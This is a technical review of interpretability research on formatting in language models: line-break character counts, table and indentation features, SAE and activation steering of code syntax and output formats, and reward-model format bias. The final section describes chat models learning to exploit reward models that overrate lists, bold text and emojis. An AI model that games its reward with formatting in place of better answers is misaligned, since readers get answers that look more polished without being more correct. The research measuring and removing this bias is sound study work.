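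The model therefore counts characters from wherever the heads locate the start of the line. Markers that it learned from code can move that point away from the last newline character. The marker and position readings are both partly right here, because the model uses markers to compute the position.

This doesn't fully explain the result. Strings such as `}}` also suggest that the text may not be wrapped prose, which could lower the probability of a newline without affecting the count. The link between attention and newline probability across the strings supports the counting explanation, but it is a correlation. Measuring the count at "called", with and without the string, would be a more direct test.

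### The count in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes tests for a character count in several families of open models, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In the table, the second column shows how often a model's most likely token contained a newline where a line ended. The next two columns show the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, and its R² there. The last column shows how much of the variance among the average vectors lies in three dimensions.

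| Model | Newlines predicted | Best layer | R² | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole family) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

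Model size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts newlines. The largest GPT-2 model predicted only 19.7% of them, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410M. T-Tech suggests that the difference comes from the training data, in particular how much formatted text it contains. This is plausible, but the two families also have different tokenizers. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because they cover only the places where a newline was due, so predicting one too early doesn't lower them.

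A clear count doesn't guarantee good line breaks. The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one predicted nearly twice as many newlines. Conversely, Gemma 3 4B has a low R² although its family does well on the task. A linear probe fits a straight line, so it can underestimate how clearly a model represents a count that lies on a strongly curved path.

The count was clearest in the first two layers of Haiku, but in later layers of every open model. Three dimensions also usually contained as much of the variance in the open models as six did in Haiku. This second difference may come partly from the text, since T-Tech used a single line width.

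In the stronger models, the curve makes about one turn every 155 characters, close to the length of the lines. This alone is weak evidence that the models compute with rotations, and the interventions are stronger evidence. When a set of vectors changes smoothly over a range, PCA often produces waves about as long as the range, whatever the vectors represent.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found the character count most clearly in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an R² of 0.86 and 96.8% of the variance in three dimensions. Removing these dimensions sharply increased the model's line-break error, the average distance in characters between its break and the correct place. Removing three random dimensions had almost no effect.

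Todd and colleagues then trained a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 vectors closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding the model for a correct newline. For comparison, they trained another set on the newlines in the usual way.

| | Average error in characters | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |
| Trained on newlines | 4.6 | 0.73 |

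Training on the helix nearly halved the error, so the helix is clearly related to line breaking. But the model trained on newlines did better with a helix hardly tidier than the original. When the researchers copied the improved helix from either trained model into the original one, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement must therefore come from changes outside these three dimensions. Good line breaks require a count in layer 5, but the precision of that count doesn't seem to limit the original model.

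### What the labels missed

T-Tech also identified individual count latents in public dictionaries. In layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, latent 126269 of the Llama Scope dictionary is most active about 62 characters into a line. In layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B, latent 44341 of Gemma Scope is most active at about 69 characters. In both models, the peaks of the 20 latents that vary most with position cover nearly the whole line, so the count is spread over a family of latents, as it is in Haiku.

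Every line in the test was about 150 characters long, so the point 62 characters into a line was always about 88 characters from the end. The latent in Llama could be tracking either number. Wrapping the same documents at 100 characters would distinguish the two. A latent that tracks characters used would still peak near character 62, while one that tracks characters remaining would peak near character 12.

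The automatic labels for these latents were often plausible but missed their role in tracking position. The snippets that most strongly activate a count latent contain different words at roughly the same distance from a newline, and a labelling model won't find that distance unless it counts characters.

People had the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues looked through examples for dozens of latents that all seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the differences became clear only when they ran the latents on text wrapped at known widths. For instance, one family of latents is active after newlines and responds to how much space was left when the line ended, though it could easily pass for a group of newline detectors. The space left helps predict the next word. If a line ended three characters short of the limit, the next word must have at least three letters, because a shorter word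 would have fitted on that line.

The team also made little progress when they first tried probes and interventions without a dictionary, because they were probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They later used the latents to find that the count and the width were separate, and the synthetic text to find what each latent did.

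### How the count forms in training

A character count is useful only once the rest of the model can act on it. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks in synthetic text of a fixed width. The curve for the character count emerged fairly suddenly, just as the model began to predict line breaks accurately.

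Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but removing it harmed the predictions more and more as the curve took shape. Chaudhari identifies the change as an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat in most directions but falls in a few. As evidence, the attention weights changed along only a few directions, and the loss surface briefly curved downwards in one of them. Starting from smaller initial weights delayed the change.

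This suggests that the model learns the curve because it helps to place newlines. The small model had an easier task than Haiku, though. Its training text had only one line width, so it never had to infer the width from earlier lines. The results therefore don't show when the boundary heads would form.

### Tables, indentation and lists

Comparing the length so far with an expected length would also be useful for other kinds of layout. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) reports the same comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when the model is asked for sentences of a given number of words. Three attention heads in layer 18 respond more and more strongly as the sentence approaches the requested length. Their queries and keys lie on matching curves, like those in Haiku.

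The heads also work when the prompt doesn't state the length. The researchers gave the model two random strings between backticks, both 30, 40 or 50 characters long, followed by a third. When they replaced the activations at the two closing backticks with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model thus stores a string's length at its closing delimiter, as it stores a line's width at its newline.

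Dunefsky and colleagues searched 10,000 samples of the Pile for other places where these heads respond as they do near the end of a sentence. One example they picked out is a plain-text table with cells padded by spaces to the same width. The heads respond near the end of each cell, so they probably get the expected width from the row above. The evidence for tables comes only from strongly activating examples, since the interventions covered strings and sentences but not tables.

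Markdown tables often have no padding, in which case the model has to track its row and column rather than the cell's width. Using 20 synthetic tables, Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Haiku that are each active on the vertical bars of one row or column. In larger tables, the directions for row and column numbers form curves similar to the curve for character counts, but the researchers didn't test what the model does with them.

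Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied tables, indentation and brackets in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. Linear probes identified the column of a markdown table with at least 98% accuracy, the row with 75 to 82%, and the indentation level of Python code with about 94%. For each feature, the researchers replaced a token's values along the three main directions among the average vectors with those of a token from another row, column or level. Probe accuracy dropped by 49 to 83 percentage points, compared with at most one point for random directions. Bassi and Tomar note that this shows where the information is, but not whether the model uses it when it writes.

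It is less clear whether these counts have the same geometry as character counts. For table columns, a single direction contains more than 90% of the variance. The paper treats this as a replication of the curve in Haiku, but that curve needs six dimensions, which makes it quite different from a nearly straight line. Bracket depth also passes this test, yet in Gemma 2 2B the average vectors for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, and only depth 0 is clearly different. This looks more like a representation of being inside brackets than a count. The SAE latents for indentation and table rows similarly tend to distinguish the first value (no indentation or the first row) from the rest, rather than track the exact level.

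Python code at different indentation levels also contains different things. Imports and function definitions are mostly at level 0, while `return` is nearly always deeper. A probe or a latent could respond to these differences instead of the spaces. Putting a whole file inside an `if True:` block would move every line one level deeper and leave its words unchanged. Indenting the same file by two spaces per level instead of four would show whether the feature follows the number of spaces or the depth of nesting.

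Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on bulleted and numbered lists. The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to a given place in a list may count items, but nobody has changed that count to see whether the list ends earlier or later. The heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could be tested on lists, because a request for five tips sets a target length much as a request for a ten-word sentence does. If the same three heads respond more strongly towards the fifth item, and replacing the "five" in their input with a "three" makes the model stop after the third, then lists use the same mechanism as sentences.

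## Steering code syntax and output format

Researchers can also change a feature while a model writes and observe the format of its output. If amplifying a feature makes the model produce bullets or code fences (the lines of backticks around a block of code), the feature influences those tokens, but it may activate on something quite different when the model reads text.

### Adding, clamping and conditional steering

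Additive steering pushes the residual stream by the same amount at every token:

```
h′ = h + α d
```

Here h is the residual-stream vector, d is a direction of length one, such as a latent's decoder direction, and α is the strength. Clamping instead sets a latent to a chosen value v, so the push depends on the latent's current activation f(h):

```
h′ = h + (v − f(h)) d
```

Conditional steering pushes only where some test is met, for example where the latent's activation exceeds a threshold θ:

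```
h′ = h + α d   if f(h) > θ,   otherwise h′ = h
```

Suppose a bullet latent has activations of 0, 2 and 6 on three successive tokens. Adding its direction with α = 5 shifts all three tokens by 5. Clamping the latent at 5 shifts them by 5, 3 and −1. Conditional steering with θ = 1 and α = −5 leaves the first token unchanged and shifts the other two by −5. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a version of conditional steering in which the direction combines several latents that are more active in a target corpus than in a neutral one.

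A steering strength is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's activations. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the residual-stream vectors had an average length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model, so the experiments used strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10, respectively. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports that the best strength is about half the typical size of a layer's activations, and that only a narrow range around it is usable. It also reports that clamping was more effective than adding.

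Some experimenters edit a latent, decode the whole dictionary and put the reconstructed vector back into the model. The reconstruction is imperfect and could change the output by itself, so *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) instead adds the decoder direction to the original vector.

### Suppressing regular expressions in generated code

A regular expression, or regex, is a compact pattern for matching text, such as `\d{4}` for four digits. Fuzz tests feed a program many varied inputs to look for failures. The company Benchify wanted language models to write fuzz tests without regexes, but the models kept using them. In December 2024, a case study called SIEVE tried to solve this problem with sparse autoencoders.

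For *sieve coding*, Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on layers 8, 10 and 12 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. They don't recommend the dictionaries for general use because this text is so specialised.

*Sam Marks's Shortform* gives an outside account of the comparison. Benchify had already tried better prompts and asking a second model to rewrite the answers, and had given up on both. As a third baseline, the SIEVE team trained probes on examples with and without regexes, then used the probes' directions to detect regexes and steer away from them. The SAE latents did better than the probes and had fewer side effects than Marks expected. He doesn't give success rates, so his account supports the ranking of the methods but not an estimate of how many regexes remained or how many tests broke.

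The thread also describes the steering code, which computes the activations of the chosen latents at each token and shifts the model along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount. An inactive latent causes no shift, so code without regexes should stay mostly unchanged, which would explain the small side effects.

Marks was surprised that this gave finer control than a prompt. He thought Benchify's instructions were so long and complicated that the model couldn't follow them all, and that fixing the regex problem in the prompt caused problems elsewhere. He expected larger models to handle such instructions better. He put the chance that the team had just been unlucky with their probes at about 30%. Someone replying to his thread asked why one couldn't detect regexes in the output with ordinary code and sample again. Marks thought this would mean discarding whole blocks rather than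 lines, but agreed that the team should test it.

Marks said that SIEVE, if its results held up, would be the first known use of SAEs on a problem that arose in practice. The team left it as a case study rather than putting it into production, while Benchify gave priority to other work. A month later, *AxBench* (2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and other methods on many concepts, and even simple baselines did better than SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) narrowed the gap by using labelled datasets, rather than a language model's descriptions, to identify the latents, but prompting still did better. SIEVE therefore looks like a favourable case for SAEs, in which the prompt was already overloaded and examples were awkward to collect.

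### Steering towards a format without asking for it

SIEVE suppressed one kind of syntax. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) instead tried to produce formats, without using a dictionary. They paired prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same prompts plus a request for valid JSON (a data format that uses braces, quoted names and commas). At the last token of each prompt, they subtracted the residual stream without the request from the one with it. They then averaged the differences and scaled the result to length one to get a direction u for the instruction.

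The strength changes from token to token:

```
c = z̄ − h · u
h′ = h + c u
```

Here z̄ is the average projection onto u when the prompt includes the request. After the change, the projection is exactly z̄, since h′ · u = h · u + c. The method therefore works like clamping for formats, although the researchers call it additive.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 163 format prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The instructions covered features such as JSON, quotation marks, letter case, highlighted text and the language of the answer.

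| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction left out | about 10% | about 30% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 60–90% | clearly higher in two of the four models |

The 10% are accidental, as when an answer happens to contain no commas. Steering alone tripled that rate, but giving the instruction in the prompt worked at least twice as well. Writing in lowercase and highlighting text with markdown were among the instructions on which Phi-3 improved most. An instruction to end with a particular sentence was harder, because the sentence differed from prompt to prompt and the averaged direction couldn't contain all of them.

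Stolfo and colleagues also checked which tokens each direction promotes. The bullet-list direction promotes `•` and `*`, and the JSON direction promotes `[{` and "json". The lowercase direction promotes "lower" and "lowest", which are words about the instruction rather than examples of following it. The capitals direction, taken from a later layer, promotes capitalised pieces such as "FOR" and "AND".

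Their attempt to exclude words shows that a direction may not have the effect suggested by the prompts used to compute it. They computed a direction from requests such as "ensure the word does not appear in the answer", expecting it to suppress the word, but it promoted the word instead. To make the model avoid a word, they had to compute the direction for including it and subtract that.

The length direction came from requests to be brief rather than requests for a particular number of sentences. One film plot from Phi-3 shrank from 15 sentences and 324 words without steering to 3 sentences and 81 words at strength 20, and to one sentence of 23 words at strength 40. The direction controls brevity in general and needn't involve a count like the one Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct keeps when it writes a sentence of a requested length.

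Steering lowered average answer quality slightly, about as much as adding the instruction did, but a few outputs became repetitive or nonsensical. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) attributes such failures partly to fixed settings, and its method adjusts the steering strength at each step according to how plausible the resulting text is.

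### Single latents, and labels that don't predict the effect

Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, ran this kind of test on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using SAE latents from layer 31 as well as averaged differences. To find candidate latents, he listed the most active ones at the last token of each prompt, with and without the instruction, and kept those that appeared only with it. He then removed the instruction and steered with one latent at a time.

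| Task | Prompted | Averaged difference | Best single latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 67.1% (only the word "JSON" added) | 97.6% | 43.9% |
| Lowercase | 80.0% | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Uppercase | 70.1% | 65.5% | 81.6% |

Without an instruction or steering, the model never wrote entirely in lowercase or capitals. Steering beat the full written instruction on both letter-case tasks here, unlike in the averages from Stolfo and colleagues. The percentages are consistent with tests of 82 to 90 prompts each, so steering's lead on the uppercase task amounts to about ten prompts and comes from a single run.

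The latents' labels were a poor guide to these results. Steering with the three latents whose labels related to JSON gave accuracies of 43.9% (latent 5340), 25.6% (latent 720) and zero (latent 7211). The two latents that produced lowercase text, 5821 and 16364, had labels about other things, such as audio and punctuation. The best latent for uppercase text, 14689, had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements.

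That last label may be less wrong than it looks, because user agreements often put warranty disclaimers in capitals. A latent that responds to long capitalised passages would have many such disclaimers among its top examples, and a labelling model could easily identify the genre without noticing the capitals. Running latent 14689 on a user agreement in ordinary case and on a news story in capitals would show which of the two it responds to.

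The letter-case scores also need a check on quality. Xie used a strength of 200 for single latents, and elsewhere he reports that constant steering can make a model repeat one word. A program that checks only for lowercase would accept an answer of "since since since". Steering with a random direction of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to the latent. For mathematical reasoning, Xie reduced the strength quickly during the answer, which reduced repetition, but for formats he kept it constant. Steering that fades might be enough to produce a JSON object, since the model can continue the object once it has opened it.

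He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *SAIF* that steering with a single latent didn't work at all. Their tasks were translation, summarization and including a keyword, so the results apply more to instructions in general than to markup. They steered with the latents that were most consistently active when an instruction was present, each at its average activation. For French translation with Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was near zero with fewer than five latents, peaked at 15 and fell again by 30. At the peak, the model followed the instruction fully in about a quarter of cases and at least partly in about 65 to 70%, compared with 75% when the instruction was in the prompt and there was no steering.

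He and colleagues conclude that an instruction needs several concepts, but adding latents also makes the combined steering vector longer. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* added three nearly perpendicular directions of length one and got a vector of length 1.72. By the same geometry, 15 would give a length of nearly four. Xie's single latents may have worked because he amplified them far more, and because letter case is a simpler target than a translation. Comparing one latent with 15 at the same total length would separate the effect of more concepts from the effect of a longer vector.

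SAIF worked best in the last layer, where it at least partly succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 33% in the layer before. Directions in the last layer act almost directly on next-token scores, so success there shows that the latents promote French words, but it is little evidence that earlier layers use them to detect a request for French.

### Choosing a format and keeping its syntax valid

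Producing something that looks like JSON is easier than keeping every quote and bracket matched. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (2026) describes one practitioner's attempt to use steering to improve JSON output from the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had to extract personal details from text. The share of valid outputs fell from 86.8% without steering to 24.4% with it, and many of the steered outputs had lost quotation marks in the middle of otherwise recognisable objects.

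The article tested a direction averaged from the differences between 100 pairs of good and bad examples, not an SAE latent as its title suggests. The bad examples included wrong extractions as well as broken JSON, so the direction mixed format with content. The experiment also steered four layers at once. The article is therefore weak evidence about formatting latents.

The author argues that steering can't produce valid JSON because JSON requires the model to track which strings and brackets are open. Xie's 97.6% contradicts the strong form of this claim, though a weaker form fits both results. A constant push can make the model choose a format, but the model's own computation still has to match the brackets, and the push can disrupt it. In the practitioner's test, the model was already writing JSON, so steering could improve the output only a little but could damage it considerably.

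Constrained decoding finally worked. In this method, a program tracks the state of the JSON and blocks any token that would make it invalid. A repair tool fixed the remaining outputs. Constrained decoding is a more natural choice when the goal is valid syntax rather than an understanding of the model.

### A code correctness latent that promotes whitespace

In Python, layout is part of the syntax, so a latent for correct code is hard to separate from one for well-formatted code. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for correctness latents in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. They used a benchmark of 1,000 short Python problems, each with three tests, and counted a solution as correct if it passed all three. The model solved 29.9%.

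They recorded Gemma Scope latents at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its solution. For detection, they chose latents that activated more strongly before correct solutions than before incorrect ones, or the reverse. For steering, they chose latents that were active before one kind of solution and inactive before the other. The two rules selected different latents.

The latent meant to predict correct code, 14439 in layer 16, responded to formatting tokens and flagged well-formatted wrong code as correct. Only 36.2% of the solutions it selected were correct. The latent for incorrect code, 5441 in layer 19, had an F1 of 0.821, which Tahimic and Cheng describe as reliable. But about 70.1% of the solutions were wrong, so a detector that always predicted failure would have a precision of 0.701, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The latent's AUC was only about 0.6, so it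 detects errors at most slightly better than chance.

To steer the model, Tahimic and Cheng added the direction of latent 11225 in layer 16 with a strength of 29. This fixed 4.04% of the wrong solutions and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. In 1,000 problems, it would fix about 28 solutions and break about 44, so steering on every problem makes the model worse. They suggest steering only when the model is likely to fail, but the weak detector makes this difficult.

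Latent 11225 mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comments, but Tahimic and Cheng note that some repaired programs also had better algorithms. In one, a loop that counted the letters replaced a line that set every letter count to zero. They conclude that the promoted tokens alone are a poor guide to what steering does.

They then removed the direction permanently by changing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. This broke 83.6% of the correct solutions, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control latent. The model often wrote only comments or nothing. They take this as evidence that the latent is necessary for generating correct code.

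A formatting explanation fits at least as well. The prompt ended with the comment "# Solution:", so the model had to start a new line and write code. A latent that promotes whitespace at this point could help start the program, and removing it could leave the model writing more comments instead. Amplifying it might also favour programs with several indented lines over one-line answers, which would sometimes help. The control latent doesn't rule this out, because it came from layer 1 and had no special connection to code. A better test would put the function's first line in the prompt. Removing the latent should then do much less damage if it only helps start the code.

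The same selection rule failed to find a latent for producing incorrect code. The latent it selected had been active before more wrong solutions than correct ones, but it mostly promotes variants of "eight", and amplifying it made the model repeat the digit 8.

### Measuring detection and output in the same latent

Additive steering uses only a latent's decoder direction. Replacing the encoder direction, which determines what activates the latent, with any other vector would not change the steered output. A latent that produces bullets might detect earlier bullets, a request for a list, a colon at the end of a line or a topic that people often present in lists. In each case, training could plausibly connect the latent to bullets. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* therefore argues that a label based on top examples may describe when a latent is active without describing what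 it causes.

Suppression tells us more about what latents detect. In SIEVE, the shift depended on each latent's activation, so it could remove regexes only if the latents were active at the relevant points in the text. SIEVE also used the latents to classify text, which makes it the best example here of the same units both detecting a feature and affecting output. Even so, a latent could become active because the model is about to write a regex rather than because it has read one.

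SAIF reports the opposite case. Latent 15425 in the last layer of Gemma 2 2B is active on text about translation and on the names of languages, but amplifying it alone, at the strength He and colleagues used, never made the model follow the instruction to translate.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives latents in Gemma 2 models an input score and an output score. The input score is high if a latent is active on the same tokens that it promotes. The output score is high if amplifying the latent makes the model produce those tokens. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the target. The latent most clearly active on `•` may therefore be a bad choice for producing bullets.

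*AxBench* also scores detection and steering, but it compares whole methods and uses a language model to judge the steered text. Formats allow a stricter test, because a program can count bullets or check whether code parses. To test a bullet latent, an experimenter could record its activation on matched pairs of texts with and without bullets, then amplify it on neutral prompts and suppress it on prompts that normally produce lists. Steering with random directions of the same length would serve as the control. The latent responds to the request rather than the markup if it is active on "give me a list" but inactive on existing bullets, and amplifying it still produces bullets.

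## Formatting features in reward models and preference training

Chat models learn much of their formatting from preference training. Usually, people or other models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives bulleted answers higher scores, the chat model will learn to write more bullets, whether or not they help the reader.

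*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that many judges favour answers with lists, links, bold text and emojis. The judges included human raters, GPT-4 and top-ranking models from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data towards a format was enough to give the model a significant bias. A chat model trained against that reward model easily learned to exploit the bias, because adding a list is usually easier than improving an answer.

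When two answers are equally correct, a reader may have good reason to prefer the formatted one, since numbered steps are easier to follow than a paragraph. The preference becomes a problem when formatting outweighs correctness.

### Selecting latents with matched pairs

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, searched reward models for latents that respond to markdown and switched them off without any retraining. They measure format bias on a prompt x as the difference between a reward model's scores r for two answers with the same content:

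```
Δ(x) = r(x, markdown answer) − r(x, plain answer)
```

To find the latents, they asked GPT-4.1 mini to write questions with answers in markdown, then to copy each answer without the markup, leaving the words unchanged. They removed near-duplicates and faulty copies from 1,000 such pairs and kept 500, split equally among coding, mathematics, reasoning and general conversation.

One pair gives tips for a surprise birthday party. The markdown answer has a header and three bullets, each with a phrase in bold. The plain answer has the same three tips, each on its own line, but it leaves out the header's words, "Planning Tips", as well as its hash signs, so the wording of the two answers doesn't match exactly.

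The researchers ran a reward model on both versions of each answer and converted its activations into latents with the public Llama Scope dictionaries. For each latent j and pair i, they averaged the activation over the tokens of each version and took the difference, dᵢⱼ. A latent then gets a high score if the difference is large on average and similar from pair to pair:

```
score_j = μ̄_j / (σ̄_j + ε)
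```

Here μ̄ is the mean of the differences and σ̄ is their variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across all latents, and ε is a small constant. If ε is 0.01, a latent for bold markers with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.05 scores 6.7. A latent for code fences might have a mean of 0.8 but score only 2.0, because it is strongly active in the coding answers and inactive in most of the others, which gives it a variance of 0.4. A latent that hardly ever activates has almost no variance, so it could reach the top of the list if ε were very small.

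The researchers selected the ten highest-scoring latents from those that were more active on markdown. When the reward model scores a new answer, their method encodes the residual stream in the layers that contain these latents, sets the ten to zero, decodes the rest and replaces the original vectors with the result.

Comparing texts with and without their markup can find latents for markdown characters, but it would miss most genre and position features that affect the score. A recipe latent would be about equally active on both versions of a recipe, so its difference would be close to zero. A latent that restarts at every line break would also change little, because the line breaks remain. Even a latent for bulleted recipes would do badly, since it would respond to the markup in only a few pairs and its variance would be high.

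### Results on six reward models

The researchers tested the method on RM-Bench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers in different styles. In its Easy comparisons the right answer has the better formatting, in Normal both answers have the same formatting, and in Hard the wrong answer has the better formatting. Let q be the right answer's lead in score due to content, and b the bonus for better formatting. The right answer wins if

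```
Easy:     q + b > 0
Normal:   q > 0
Hard:     q − b > 0
```

Lowering b should therefore raise accuracy on Hard, reduce it on Easy and leave it unchanged on Normal. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each reward model got right, before and after zeroing its ten latents. All six are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 70.3 → 71.5 |
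| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 | 69.5 → 69.1 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 | 70.5 → 70.8 |
| RewardBench 2, base | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 | 69.9 → 69.2 |
| RewardBench 2, instruct | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 | 70.1 → 70.8 |
| Tulu 3 | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 | 66.5 → 68.1 |

On average, accuracy rose by 7.3 points on Hard and fell by 5.1 on Easy. It also fell by about one point on Normal, where formatting gives neither answer an advantage, so the method slightly worsens judgements of content. Overall accuracy rose by less than half a point.

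The method thus mostly exchanges one kind of error for another, but that can still be worthwhile. A chat model learns to produce whatever its reward model scores too highly, so well-formatted wrong answers are likely to become more common as training goes on. Before the change, four of the six reward models did worse than chance on Hard, and Tulu's was wrong about two times in three.

Zeroing the latents reduced the average gap between Easy and Hard from 42 points to 29.5, so about 70% of the gap remained. The table therefore doesn't support the claim by Sun, Yu and colleagues that zeroing the latents eliminates format-based differences. Part of the remaining gap may come from lower-ranked latents. When the researchers zeroed up to 50 latents in the Skywork model, the three accuracies moved closer together, and the average was highest with 30 latents, at about 72.1%. Other differences between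 the answers, such as length, may also account for some of the gap.

Putting decoded vectors back into the model could also change the results. In layers 0 to 9, reconstruction without zeroing any latent changed the Skywork model's scores by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, depending on the layer. The researchers don't report RM-Bench accuracy with reconstruction alone, which would be the natural control.

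Another of their experiments provides a partial check. They repeated the selection for the Skywork model with different numbers of pairs:

| Pairs used | Latents shared with the original ten | Change on Easy | Change on Normal | Change on Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | −8.1 | −4.6 | +0.8 |
| 100 | 6 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| 500 | 10 | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9 | −4.7 | −0.9 | +6.8 |

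The method reconstructs the vectors in every row of the table, but accuracy on Hard rose substantially only with 500 or more pairs. Reconstruction alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain, unless the selected latents were in quite different layers. The gain also seems to depend heavily on a few latents, since with 100 pairs, six of the ten latents were the same but most of the gain was missing. Sun, Yu and colleagues nevertheless describe performance with 100 pairs as comparable to the original.

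They also steered without a dictionary, by subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain answers from the residual stream at every token. The Skywork model's accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy and 54.0% on Normal, and rose to 81.5% on Hard. They conclude that removing the bias requires a sparse dictionary, because the average difference mixes format with content.

The fall on Normal suggests that the subtraction removed information about content. But the other two results look like an overcorrection, since the reward model now usually chose the answer with worse formatting. Subtracting the full difference from every answer, including plain ones, in several layers could easily have that effect. A fairer comparison would tune the strength of the subtraction, or remove only each token's component along the direction.

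The method also works on models other than Llama and features other than markdown. In a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, it raised accuracy on Hard from 39.1% to 44.8% and hardly changed accuracy on Normal. When the researchers added phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers in 200 mathematics and coding comparisons, the Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. Zeroing latents for politeness raised it to 66.0%.

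### The bold-marker latent and its neighbours

One of the highest-ranked latents, number 10175 in layer 3 of Llama Scope, is active on bold markers (`**`). Its automatic label describes it as responding to sections that highlight key features or attributes of items, and doesn't mention bold or markdown. The label probably reflects where the examples came from, because two of the three that Sun, Yu and colleagues quote are property listings describing features such as fresh paint and hardwood floors. The other introduces two people on a podcast or panel, with their names in bold.

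The listings also suggest that the latent responds to the characters rather than to their function. In one listing, the double asterisks seem to separate the selling points rather than make any of them bold. The table gives four more latents that the researchers describe, with shortened labels.

| Layer and latent | Automatic label | Active in the quoted examples on |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 46824 | formatting elements or emphasis | double asterisks, including stray ones between sentences |
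| 1, 49738 | software installation and usage instructions | headers and code blocks in software documentation |
| 3, 10175 | sections highlighting key features or attributes | `**` in property listings and around names |
| 3, 41935 | data structures and functions in programming | `**` and underscores used for emphasis |
| 3, 20985 | programming or code syntax | `*` and `-` between items in code comments |

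Latent 41935 responds to two different ways of marking emphasis, so it may represent something more general than a particular string. At least three of the five labels describe subject matter, so a search of the dictionary for formatting labels would miss those latents.

Latent 20985 ranks highly on the difference between the markdown and plain answers in the matched pairs, so it must respond to something in the markup, probably the `*` or `-` at the start of a list item. The top examples quoted for it all seem to come from 3D printer code, so on their own they would also fit a latent for that kind of program. But few of the answers in the matched pairs can be about 3D printers, so such a latent wouldn't explain the high ranking.

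Each latent's effect on the score is less clear because the researchers zeroed all ten together. Latent 10175 might account for much of the change or almost none of it. Zeroing it alone, on answers whose only markup is bold, would measure its contribution.

Most of the 100 highest-ranked latents were in layers 1 to 3, and Sun, Yu and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode format bias as a surface signal. However, they searched only layers 0 to 9 of the model's 32. The Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and reconstruct the reward models' activations poorly after layer 9, probably because reward training changed the later layers more. The pairs also favour marker features, which a model can compute early because they depend mainly on the tokens.

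The dictionaries contained the bold-marker latent before anyone applied them to a reward model, so the base model could already detect bold text. Reward training must have changed how that information affects the final score, and this could happen in any later layer. The experiment locates some of the detectors that the bias depends on, but not the step at which detecting a marker raises the score.

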